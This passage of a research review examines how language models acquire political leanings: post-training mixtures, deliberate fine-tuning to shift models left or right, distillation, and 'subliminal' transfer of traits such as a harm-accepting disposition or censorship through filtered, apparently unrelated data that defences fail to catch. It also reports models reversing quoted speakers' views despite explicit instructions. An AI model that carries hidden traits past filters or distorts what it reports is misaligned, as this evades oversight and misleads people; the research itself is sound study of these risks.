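On questions covered in training, every sequence exaggerated the imbalance on average. On new questions, the models still shifted towards the majority in the data, but less than the data did, hence the minus signs. The exaggeration also mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but their answers still followed the mixture.

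Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a second round of training on example answers worked best for correcting a leaning. A roughly balanced set, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers, brought every starting version back to the middle. DPO left most of the original preference in place when the data were balanced, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. The sequences with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct, but the comparison is not quite fair because their first two stages both used the original one-sided mixture, which taught those models the preference twice. The team also found that a preference can pass to another model through distillation.

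The training data in these experiments consisted mainly of opinions, whereas real post-training data are mostly about other things. Amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in general tasks, but the exact figures probably don't carry over to commercial models. The importance of the example answers seems likely to carry over. In both this study and Bhatia and colleagues', the example answers readily shifted models toward whichever leaning they expressed, so two companies could start from similar base models and unintentionally produce models with different leanings.

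### Changing a model after release

*PoliTune*, by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, showed that changing an open-weight model's leaning takes little equipment. They further trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on a single data-centre graphics processor, an NVIDIA A40, using LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. The right-leaning material came from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and the left-leaning material came from Reddit. A larger Llama model filtered the posts and turned them into about 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. For DPO, it also wrote pairs of contrasting answers, 2,800 for the right-leaning training and 2,300 for the left-leaning training.

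GPT-4 then scored the models' replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), with 10 as neutral. After training on the right-leaning examples, Llama 3's replies scored close to 20. Its position on the Political Compass also moved right, and training on the left-leaning examples moved it left. The score is based on five direct requests for opinions, two of them identical, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle less obvious topics. The training also had uneven results, and one Mistral version trained on left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian.

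Rozado had earlier used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5, a closed model. LeftWingGPT was trained on 34,434 pieces of text, including magazine articles and machine-written answers, and RightWingGPT on 31,848. LeftWingGPT's data totalled 7.6 million tokens, about 1/700,000 of the text used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Both models moved in the intended direction on all the tests, and in the 2025 comparison they were further from the centre than any other model. But RightWingGPT used only slightly more Republican than Democratic phrases, so a model can move much further on one measure than on another. The third version, DepolarizingGPT, was trained to combine both sides' perspectives and ended up closer to the centre.

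The leanings of closed models can therefore be changed too, but the company can withdraw the service, whereas anyone can share an altered open-weight model under a similar name. Kamal and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on neutral text can shift the scores, so an organisation using an adapted copy of Llama 3 or Mistral would need to test it again.

### Does safety training make closed models lean further?

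Safety training teaches models to avoid harmful or offensive answers. A common explanation for the gap between open and closed models is that closed models get more of this training, which pushes them left. This is plausible, since an answer that avoids offending minorities, for example, may also sound progressive. But companies don't disclose enough about how they train closed models for outsiders to compare how much safety training each model received.

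The closest experimental evidence is against the idea that safety training causes the leaning. Bhatia and colleagues used preference datasets including HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements of which answers are more helpful and less harmful. Training on HH-RLHF left the smaller Llama's stance on abortion almost unchanged with all three methods. This is one published example from a small model, and a company may use far more safety data of a different kind.

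Safety training could also act earlier, through the example answers used in instruction training. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Josh Engels and others that found that instruction training drives the safety behaviour of Gemini, a closed model. If companies write cautious answers to political questions at that stage, those examples could shape both a model's refusals and its opinions. They might then make the model more neutral, as with WildChat, rather than move it to the left.

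Refusal rates are a poor substitute for the missing information, and they don't obviously support the claim. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused about half the survey questions in Wang and colleagues' test, which suggests fairly heavy safety training, but it was the fourth least slanted of the 20 models in Rozado's ranking. Grok, a closed model, almost never refused in Anthropic's test, but American readers rated it the most left-leaning in late 2025.

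Researchers could test directly whether safety training causes a political leaning by using an open model with published training data, such as Olmo 3. They could repeat its post-training with the safety examples replaced by the same amount of other material, then compare the two versions' answers to political questions. If the version without safety training leaned just as far, safety training would look like a weak explanation for closed models' leanings too, though only their developers could rule it out.

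## How training on another model's answers passes on its opinions

The example answers that set a chat model's starting stance often come from another chat model, because machine-written answers cost much less than human ones. If a model picks up opinions from these answers, an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's replies could end up with ChatGPT's leanings. Any resemblance between the two would then be weak evidence about whether open or closed release affects a model's leanings.

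### Four routes from teacher to student

The simplest way to learn from a proprietary model is to copy what it writes. A developer sends the teacher thousands of requests, saves the replies and trains the student to predict them. For a request x and a reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training loss is

L = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where p_S is the probability the student gives each token after seeing the request and the earlier tokens. Training lowers the loss by making the teacher's words more probable. Copying can pass on anything that shows in the replies, such as a stated opinion, a habit of leaving out one side's arguments, or a refusal. Collecting more replies doesn't correct the teacher's faults, since a student can inherit persistent errors even from abundant data, as *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes.

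A developer who can see the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match those instead. At each position, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for every token v in the vocabulary:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher and student is zero when their probabilities match exactly. If the teacher assigns 55% to "agree", 40% to "disagree" and 5% to "neither", a student trained to match those probabilities receives all three numbers at once. A student trained on copied replies receives one answer at a time, and needs many random samples of the same question to learn that the teacher was closely split between "agree" and "disagree". With enough samples, both methods ideally lead to the teacher's own probabilities. But if the developer saves only the teacher's most likely answer, every copy says "agree", and the student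 learns to assign that answer nearly 100% instead of 55%.

Most proprietary services withhold the probabilities this method needs. Some return them for only the few most likely tokens, which might be enough. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a preference passed most strongly when the loss kept only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens. But the teacher in those experiments scored text that the student had written, which chat services don't normally do for customers. A company that owns both models has access to all the probabilities. Google's Gemma team has used probability matching to train smaller models from larger ones. Gemma 3 27B still scored far below Gemini 2.5 Pro on cultural progressivism in the 26-model audit, though its teacher may have been a different model.

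The developer can also ask a proprietary model which of two answers is better and use its choices for preference training. Because the teacher chooses between answers instead of writing them, it can pass on an opinion only where the two differ politically, and in popular datasets they seldom do. UltraFeedback, the dataset that consistently made Bhatia and colleagues' models more supportive, contains ratings from GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-4 passed on its preferences, but nobody else rated the same answers, so it is unclear whether another rater's choices would have had the same effect.

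A model can also pick up another model's opinions without any decision by the developer, because people post chatbot answers online and those pages end up in pretraining data. The base version of OLMo-3-32B, which had no instruction training, called itself GPT in 25.6% of samples, according to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. The chatbot answers in web data come from many models, include only what users chose to publish, and are diluted by a much larger amount of human writing.

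### Transfer through unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from text that never mentions it. They told the teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to owls. A fresh copy of the same model, trained only on those numbers, became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematics solutions instead of numbers.

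They also proved a theorem about why this can happen. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher and takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, it moves towards the teacher in general. More exactly, the step can't make the student worse by the measure they used to create the teacher.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its preference for owls is 2a + b, and the number it writes is a + b. The teacher and the student are copies of this model, and both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that preference, raising a to 0.2 and b to 0.1. The teacher's preference for owls is now 0.5, and it writes 0.3. The student then learns only to write 0.3. Since a and b affect the number equally, each rises to 0.15. The student's preference for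 owls is now 0.45, although nobody trained it on owls.

If a student's liking for owls is instead calculated as 2a − 3b, the student still learns to write 0.3 in exactly the same way, but its liking for owls falls to −0.15. In a real network, the starting weights determine how each weight affects each output, which is why the theorem requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights.

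Suppose the student starts as a copy of the original model. Let g be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and J the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jg, so a training step to reduce that difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJg. The dot product of this direction with g is gᵀJᵀJg = |Jg|², which can't be negative. If the student started from a different model, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the dot product could have either sign.

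The theorem guarantees little when |Jg|² is close to zero, since hardly anything passes to the student in that case. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full outputs rather than sampled words, that nobody filters those outputs, and that both models are a single small step from their common start. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge these limits in the discussion below their post, where one of them adds that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict the experimental results. They also tried and failed to transmit one trait, wealth-seeking.

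Later experiments found that the effect is real but depends on the models and how they are trained and tested. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a change in a teacher's behaviour that reached a student with the same base. It was at most 0.32 for Llama-2-7B and 0.61 for Qwen2.5-7B. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer depended on the size of the added weights in LoRA training and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model, so "artifact" is probably too strong. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that transfer depended on the system prompt. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the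 test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only about 13% when the test used none. Its rate before training was 9%. A test can easily miss a trait that appears under one system prompt and not another.

It is also unclear how often the student acquires a preference and how often it just becomes more likely to mention something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most of these studies use teachers that like the thing being tested, so their results can't distinguish the two. A reader who replicated the owl experiment found that the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, but also somewhat more likely to name it as its least favourite. By analogy, a student that mentions the Democrats more often hasn't necessarily come to favour them.

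### When teacher and student are unrelated

Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT-5 or Claude, so they can't start a student model from them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a typical case, in which the teacher is proprietary and the student is open-weight. Experiments with number sequences also suggest that little passes between unrelated models. Cloud and colleagues found that training on these sequences passed on traits between two copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, and that it generally failed between different GPT models too.

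*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that preferences failed to transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored dogs, Qwen chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill rather than a preference. A Qwen model that had learned to count letters passed some of that ability to a copy of itself through unrelated answers, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

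*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. The teacher's bias changes which numbers it generates more or less arbitrarily, and that change is linked to the same bias only in a student with the same internal structure.

The requirement isn't absolute. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of number-sequence trials with small base models, only some of which shared starting weights. They counted how often a student liked the target animal more than all the comparison students did, whose teachers had no such preference.

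| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

All four rates were far above chance, so a preference can pass between models with different starting weights and even different designs, though much less often and usually much more weakly. Most of the Pythia models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its language.

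Probability matching worked better between unrelated models, passing on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs. But part of what it passed on was openly visible in the teacher's probabilities. Words related to the teacher's favourite animal appeared among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as they did for the original model. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, transfer from the smaller Pythia to a larger one almost disappeared.

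When an open-weight model is trained on a proprietary model's answers, the visible content of those answers is therefore the more likely carrier of opinions. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) treats a bias as a property of the text itself. It describes earlier work in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families, and none of the tested defences reliably detected them. Choices of word, emphasis and example are all visible in the text, but a filter that searches for political topics won't necessarily catch them.

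### Passing on values through ordinary tasks

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this with political and social values in their October 2026 study. They trained each teacher, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, to give the poll answers of one group, such as Democrats or Republicans. Each teacher then answered 5,000 sentence puzzles (WinoGrande), 5,000 exam questions (MMLU) and 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K). None of these called for an opinion, although some MMLU questions cover foreign policy and moral disputes. The researchers then trained three smaller base models to reproduce the answers.

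The researchers compared students of opposite teachers using the same agreement score as in their other experiments. On poll questions the teachers had seen in training, the teachers were 62.8 points apart on average. Their students were 3.6 points apart for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.6 for OLMo-2-1B, always in the teachers' direction. On new questions, the teachers were 29.2 points apart, and the students were 3.8, 1.0 and 3.8 points apart for the same three models, respectively.

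Shared starting weights don't explain this pattern. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, so it is related to the teacher, but the unrelated OLMo moved at least as much. The smallest gaps could be due to chance. When the team repeated its opinion training with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by about 4 points. If the students vary by the same amount and the pairs are independent, each student's average over 45 pairs would have a standard error of a little under 1 point. Qwen's gaps of 1.0 and 1.5 points are within about two standard errors of zero, while the other students' gaps are at least four standard errors from zero.

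Part of the apparent transfer may also come from a habit of picking certain option numbers. On the sentence puzzles, where the answer was always "1" or "2", the teachers' share of "1" answers ranged from 13% to 95%, although "1" was correct 51% of the time. A student that copies this habit will also favor certain numbers in a numbered poll, which can look like a change in values. For religion, one group's majority answer had the higher number on 67% of the questions covered in training, so a student that preferred higher numbers would seem to agree with that group. The habit can't explain all of the transfer, because the gaps were also positive when the teachers answered with letters or wrote out solutions.

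*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that a preference for one answer letter passed from teacher to student in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. If "A" always means "strongly agree" on the Political Compass Test, moving 10% of otherwise balanced answers to "A" would shift the social score by about 0.4 points. Shuffling the options prevents this error. Shuffling matters more for distilled models, because a student and its teacher could share a preference for a letter and seem to share a political position.

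### A much stronger effect from written reasoning

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a different trait, the willingness to accept harm to people in order to meet a business goal. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept such harm and another to avoid it. Both then answered science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all their teacher versions could answer correctly. They trained student models with different base models on these solutions, which contained no harmful requests or refusals.

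The next table compares the results with those of Liu, Xu and colleagues. The figures measure different traits, but the last column shows how much of the difference between the teachers was passed on to the students.

| Study | Student | Gap between teachers | Gap between students | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8 points | 3.6 points | 6% |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.8 points | 1.5 points | 2% |
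| Liu, Xu and colleagues | OLMo-2-1B | 62.8 points | 5.6 points | 9% |
| Tang and Yen | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.4 points | 27.7 points | 88% |
| Tang and Yen | Granite-4.1-8B | 31.4 points | 23.5 points | 75% |

One plausible reason for the difference is how much of the teacher's text the students were trained on. In two of the three question sets in the value-preference study, the teacher's answers were only a single number or letter, whereas Tang and Yen's students were trained on whole chains of reasoning. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in the trait, the size of the models and how the researchers trained the teachers. An easy test would be to give Liu, Xu and colleagues' politically trained teachers the longer task.

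The solutions in Tang and Yen's experiment contained no opinions for a human checker to delete, but their ordinary word choices helped pass on the teachers' leanings. At about 2% of positions in the solutions, the two teachers would have chosen different next words. The harm-accepting teacher favoured words such as "spread" and "rather" at these points, while the harm-avoiding one favoured words such as "hold" and "outcome". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the solutions didn't remove the gap.

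Transfer was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral Small, and Granite showed little sign of it. Students of the two Qwen teachers differed on business dilemmas but not consistently on standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Later preference training made students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but they remained less cautious than students of the unmodified teacher.

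Tang and Yen also had students write their own solutions while the teachers only scored the words. The gap between students fell to 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite but remained statistically significant. A teacher can therefore pass on a trait just by scoring a student's words, at least when developers can see the teacher's probabilities.

### Chinese political restrictions as a test case

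Restrictions on topics sensitive in China are useful for studying distillation because they are distinctive and an American student model is unlikely to have them already. An informal experiment in 2026 trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to 20,000 general requests, minus any that a classifier had flagged as China-sensitive. Before this training, Llama denied about 1% of a list of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, while Qwen denied about 44%. Afterward, Llama denied about 35%.

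The classifier had flagged only four of the 20,000 examples for removal. The effect may have come from general political content, which a filter for Chinese topics would miss. Direct answers about China had a larger effect. Adding 660 questions about China raised the denial rate to 48% when Qwen answered them and lowered it to about 5% when Google's Gemma did.

CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of models, got the opposite result with a different pair. It trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on finance answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an experiment described in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows*. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by cgorlla on the company's behalf, reports that DeepSeek's answers to politically sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what the team expected, but the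 trained model behaved like its American base model.

This is good evidence that a company can distil a narrow skill from a Chinese model without importing its restrictions, but weaker evidence about distillation in general. Answers to finance questions rarely reveal a teacher model's politics, and gpt-oss-120b had already been through OpenAI's post-training, whereas the Llama student was a small base model with no settled way of answering. The teacher may also have contributed little, since a version of the student trained on its own hints did nearly as well at finance, according to the security company Penligent.

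A few direct examples can be enough to transfer a restriction. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added ten of DeepSeek-R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a distillation dataset. The student model trained on it gave censored answers to 82% of test questions about Taiwan. When they added ten flat refusals instead, the figure was 98.5%. Adding more examples also spread the censorship to other sensitive topics. If ten examples are also enough in bigger datasets, filters need to be extremely thorough, because one that caught 99% of 1,000 sensitive answers would still leave ten.

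### Evidence from released models

The first open-weight imitators of ChatGPT appeared in early 2023. Stanford's Alpaca was Meta's original Llama further trained on about 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Much of the early debate was about how capable such models were. Tang and Yen cite work by Arnav Gudibande and others, who found that imitating a proprietary model's outputs doesn't necessarily reproduce its capabilities. A model trained this way can therefore pick up the other model's style and opinions without becoming as capable.

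Knowing that a model was trained on OpenAI's outputs is not enough to predict its leaning. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both Alpaca and WildChat, but the two datasets moved Bhatia and colleagues' small Llama in different directions. WildChat's answers came from later chat models replying to real users, so the version of the teacher model and the requests it received seem to have mattered more than which company made it.

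In Rozado's ranking of chat models, Nous Research's version of Mixtral 8x7B ranked as much more slanted than Mistral's own. The Nous version was trained mostly on text generated by GPT-4, which fits the idea that a model trained on another model's answers takes on its leaning. But the two versions also differed in other ways, and one pair of models is too little evidence to settle the question.

DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer case because the developer has said that it trained several smaller models on R1's answers, some starting from Alibaba's Qwen and others from Meta's Llama. On sensitive Chinese topics, R1 tends to skip its usual reasoning and give either a stock pro-government statement or a refusal. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English questions that triggered this behaviour, and 97.3% of the replies were stock statements. They also tested the smaller models and concluded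 that training on R1's answers can pass on the censorship, though imperfectly.

The Llama students are more informative than the Qwen students because Alibaba, which makes Qwen, works under the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek, so a Qwen student's restrictions might come from its base model. But Alibaba's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, so not all Chinese models refuse as R1 does.

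A developer can also start from another model's weights instead of training on its answers, and the new model then keeps whatever further training doesn't change. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers in line with Chinese political orthodoxy. The two methods are easy to confuse because people may describe both a retrained Qwen and a Llama trained on Qwen's answers as "based on" Qwen.

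Exler and colleagues' German election test includes two models with the same Qwen base but different teachers, DeepSeek's R1 32B and s1 32B. R1 wrote the training answers for the first, and Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for the original release of the second. The two models scored nearly the same, which suggests that the base mattered more than the teacher. But the s1 training set had only about 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics and science, so it offered little opportunity to pass on political views.

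Whether proprietary models taught the main DeepSeek models remains disputed. *Residual-as-Teacher* mentions OpenAI's allegation that ChatGPT served as a teacher. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers by OpenAI's models. If so, some of ChatGPT's influence may have come through those pages. Neither statement gives the number of answers, if any, that were about politics.

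### Separating a shared teacher from shared data

Two models can give similar political answers without one learning from the other. Their developers collect much of the same web text and reward similar qualities in preference training, such as politeness and care not to offend minorities. If Llama and ChatGPT both lean left, that is therefore weak evidence that either was trained on the other's answers.

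Experiments on what OLMo-3-32B calls itself show that comparing a model before and after training on a teacher's answers can overestimate the teacher's effect. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share of samples in which the model identified itself as GPT from 25.6% to 70.5%. Training on human-written answers raised it to 45.5%, so only 25 points of the 45-point increase come from using GPT-4o's answers in place of human ones. Claude Sonnet 4's answers had a larger effect. The model trained on them called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the teacher.

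A similar experiment could separate the explanations for political leaning. Researchers would pretrain two small base models on web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, replacing a small share of one model's text with pages of chatbot answers. They would then train copies of both on answers to the same requests, with each copy learning from one source: human writers, a left-leaning version of a proprietary model, or a right-leaning version of it. The invented figures below show the share of left-leaning answers the copies might give if only one explanation were true. In each pair, the first figure is for the base model without chatbot pages and the second is for the one with them.

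| Who wrote the training answers | If only copying matters | If only web text matters |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 55%, 55% | 55%, 63% |
| Left-leaning teacher | 65%, 65% | 55%, 63% |
| Right-leaning teacher | 45%, 45% | 55%, 63% |

Copying would produce differences between the rows, and web text would produce differences within each pair. Real results would probably show both. Running the experiment with and without political requests would show how much of the copying depends on visible opinions. The researchers could then test the effect of similar preference training by giving every student the same preference data and checking whether the differences between the rows shrink.

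Researchers would need to train each student more than once. If scores vary by about 4 points between training runs, as they did for Liu, Xu and colleagues, ten students per teacher would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference would take more than 60 per teacher. Pretraining a large model would be expensive, but they would need to do it only twice, and each student would then need just a short round of fine-tuning.

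## Whether stated opinions affect how a model sorts and summarises text

A government office might use a model to identify whether public comments support or oppose a rule, group comments that make the same argument, and summarise the main objections. These tasks don't require the model to give its own opinion. A model whose stated opinions favour gun control may still recognise an argument against it, just as a left-wing clerk can sort letters correctly.

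A model's questionnaire score may not predict how it sorts and summarises text, because the text supplies most of the answer. A Political Compass statement contains no evidence about which option to pick, so the model's answer depends on its training. A comment that begins "I oppose this rule because it would close my shop" makes the writer's position clear, which leaves the model little to decide when sorting it. The model's opinions could matter more when a comment is ambiguous or sarcastic, and more still in a summary, where the model chooses which arguments to include and how to word them.

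A model's opinions affect its work if its errors favour the side it takes. If a model that supports a rule mostly mistakes opponents' comments for supporters', its opinion may well be affecting the results, whereas misreading both sides equally often would make it inaccurate without reflecting its opinion. When grouping arguments, it might list five separate points for its own side and merge the other side's into one. Unequal errors alone don't prove that the model's opinion is the cause, because one side's comments may be harder to read.

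### Labelling news articles

Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models orientation tests, which placed nearly all of them on the libertarian left. They also had the models label about 1,060 news articles, which produced about 27,000 predictions. Each model read an article's headline and opening paragraph and scored it from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The reference labels came from Ground News, a news aggregator that averages the ratings of three media monitors. On average, the models' scores were 0.26 points further left than the labels.

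The shift is small and leftward, the opposite of what the most obvious effect of a model's opinions on its labels would produce. People with strong political views tend to see neutral coverage as hostile to their side, so a left-leaning model that did the same would place articles too far right. Some of the shift may just come from a cautious tendency to label articles centrist. The average label in the published counts is about 0.09 points right of centre, so a model that called every article centrist would have a shift of −0.09, a third of the observed figure.

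Ground News also rates outlets rather than individual articles. A weather report from a right-wing outlet gets the same label as its editorials, so a model that correctly calls the report neutral is marked wrong by two points. The models' errors averaged 1.6 points for outlets labelled "right" and 1.0 for those labelled "left". This could mean that models understate right-wing slant, or that the right-wing outlets in the sample published more ordinary news. The paper's claim that models recognise far-left content much better than far-right content (19.2% against 2.1%) is even weaker, because the 19.2% comes from only three articles, each read by 26 models, for a total of 78 predictions.

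A better test is whether models with stronger views make more slanted errors. Sakhawat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.065 between a model's economic position and its errors on economic news. If each model counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.44, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Cultural views don't seem to matter either, since the published averages give a correlation of about 0.08 between a model's progressive score and the shift in its labels. Grok 4 was near the centre on the Compass's economic axis (−0.4) and Gemini 2.5 Pro was far to the left (−6.5), but Grok's labels shifted further left (0.38 points) than Gemini's (0.21).

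Open and closed models differ little in the per-model results. With MiniMax-01 counted as open-weight, the 14 open models have an average shift of −0.30 and the 12 closed ones −0.22. Most of that gap comes from one small open model, Phi-3.5 mini, which had a shift of −1.06. Without it, the open average is −0.24. The open models' errors varied more, however, with an average standard deviation of 1.32 points, compared with 1.15 for the closed models.

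### Scoring television news

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* tested whether its results depended on which model did the scoring. GPT-4o had rated segments of about 800 words from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers repeated the scoring on 10,000 episodes with two closed models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and two open ones, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1.

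All four models reproduced the main findings. For example, each placed Fox News further from neutral than MSNBC and showed MSNBC and CNN moving left after the 2016 election and back towards the centre after 2020. The open models matched human ratings somewhat less closely than the closed ones, which fits their less consistent labels in the news experiment.

The models did use the scale differently. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok pushed scores towards both extremes, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre, and Llama moved them slightly left. A conservative slant, which Grok is reputed to have, should have moved its scores in one direction, so the pattern looks more like a difference in style. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini nearly always presented both sides of a question while Grok usually took one, so a habit of hedging may carry over into scoring more readily than a political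 view does. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, because a later DeepSeek model was very one-sided in the same test.

Rankings of channels therefore seem reliable, but percentages based on a cut-off do not. The study counted scores below 40 or above 60 as partisan, and by that measure over 90% of Fox News episodes were partisan. A model that scored episodes closer to the centre would give a lower percentage even if it ranked them in the same order. For the same reason, if an office changes models halfway through a consultation, its results could show a trend that isn't in the comments.

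### Giving a model a political role

Debevc and colleagues tested whether changing a model's apparent politics affected its work. They told their eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to adopt roles such as left-libertarian or right-authoritarian, which could move the larger models' Compass scores by several points. The models then did two classification tasks in English. All eight are open-weight, so the experiment provides no evidence about closed models.

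In the first task, the models judged whether 13,320 texts about ten groups of people were hateful. Political roles had a modest effect, accounting for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of a "hateful" label.

Even when the models were given no role, their accuracy depended on which group a text was about. Debevc and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a model would rate a random hateful text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.69 for texts about LGBT+ people, 0.67 for Christians, 0.58 for Black people and 0.57 for women. This order doesn't follow political lines, but the averages hide large differences in how readily the models flagged texts about each group. Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of the hateful texts about LGBT+ people and 60% of those about Christians. Its published precision implies that it also wrongly flagged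 about two-thirds of the harmless texts about LGBT+ people, compared with a quarter of those about Christians.

The second task was to decide whether each of 30 debate topics took a positive or negative view of its subject. Left-wing roles lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, right-wing roles by 11 and a centrist role by 3. Thirty topics are too few to establish whether left-wing and right-wing roles led to different mistakes. Debevc and colleagues left a direct comparison of Compass positions with hate-speech accuracy to a later version. A role is only a temporary instruction, and a leaning acquired in training might have different effects.

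### Writing from other people's opinions

The clearest signs that a model's stated opinions carry over into its work with text come from a writing task. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) asked seven models to write news articles, each based on ten short interview statements about one of 31 political topics. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning statements was 1:9, 3:7, 5:5, 7:3 or 9:1. The models could take any position, but they had to quote the speakers without distorting their meaning. GPT-4o then classified the 10,850 articles as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning.

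Before the writing task, each model made 1,116 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. The result is close to a questionnaire score, so a model's stated preferences can be compared with what it writes. The minority score in the table is the share of left-leaning articles when left-wing speakers were the minority, minus the share of right-leaning articles when right-wing speakers were the minority. A score of zero means the model treated both minorities alike.

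| Model | Weights | Chose the left-leaning statement | Minority score | Neutral articles from 5:5 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Open | 95% | 0.25 | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 92% | 0.16 | 16.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Open | 49% | 0.07 | 8.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open | 73% | 0.06 (borderline) | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open | 93% | Positive, not significant | 6.8% |
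| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 97% | Positive, not significant | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 98% | −0.01 (not significant) | 6.8% |

Several models gave a left-wing minority more help than a right-wing one, as their stated opinions would suggest. But those opinions poorly predicted the size of the difference. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement most often, yet it treated the two minorities alike, and 47% of its articles leaned right. The DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-32B are chat versions of the same Alibaba base model and stated almost identical preferences, but only the DeepSeek model clearly favoured the left-wing minority. There was also no clear divide between open-weight and proprietary models.

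Altered quotations are a more serious problem for anyone summarising a consultation. In 33% to 38% of quotations, depending on the model, the article reversed the speaker's original political view. Errors in the two directions mostly cancelled out. GPT-4o turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one in 52% of its errors, and the DeepSeek model did so in 67%. If both models altered 35% of quotations, the DeepSeek model would turn about 23% of all quotations left and 12% right. GPT-4o would turn about 18% left and 17% right, so its articles would be almost balanced overall but still misrepresent about a third of the people they quoted.

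A model would probably do better than this at summarising a consultation. Yoo and Shin told the models that they were journalists with no duty to be neutral, so the shortage of neutral articles is not surprising. Some models may have treated the instruction as permission to argue. The grading is also uncertain, because GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with two human graders but was checked only on 150 articles about immigration, all written by Qwen2.5-72B. The alterations are harder to discount, because the prompt explicitly forbade them.

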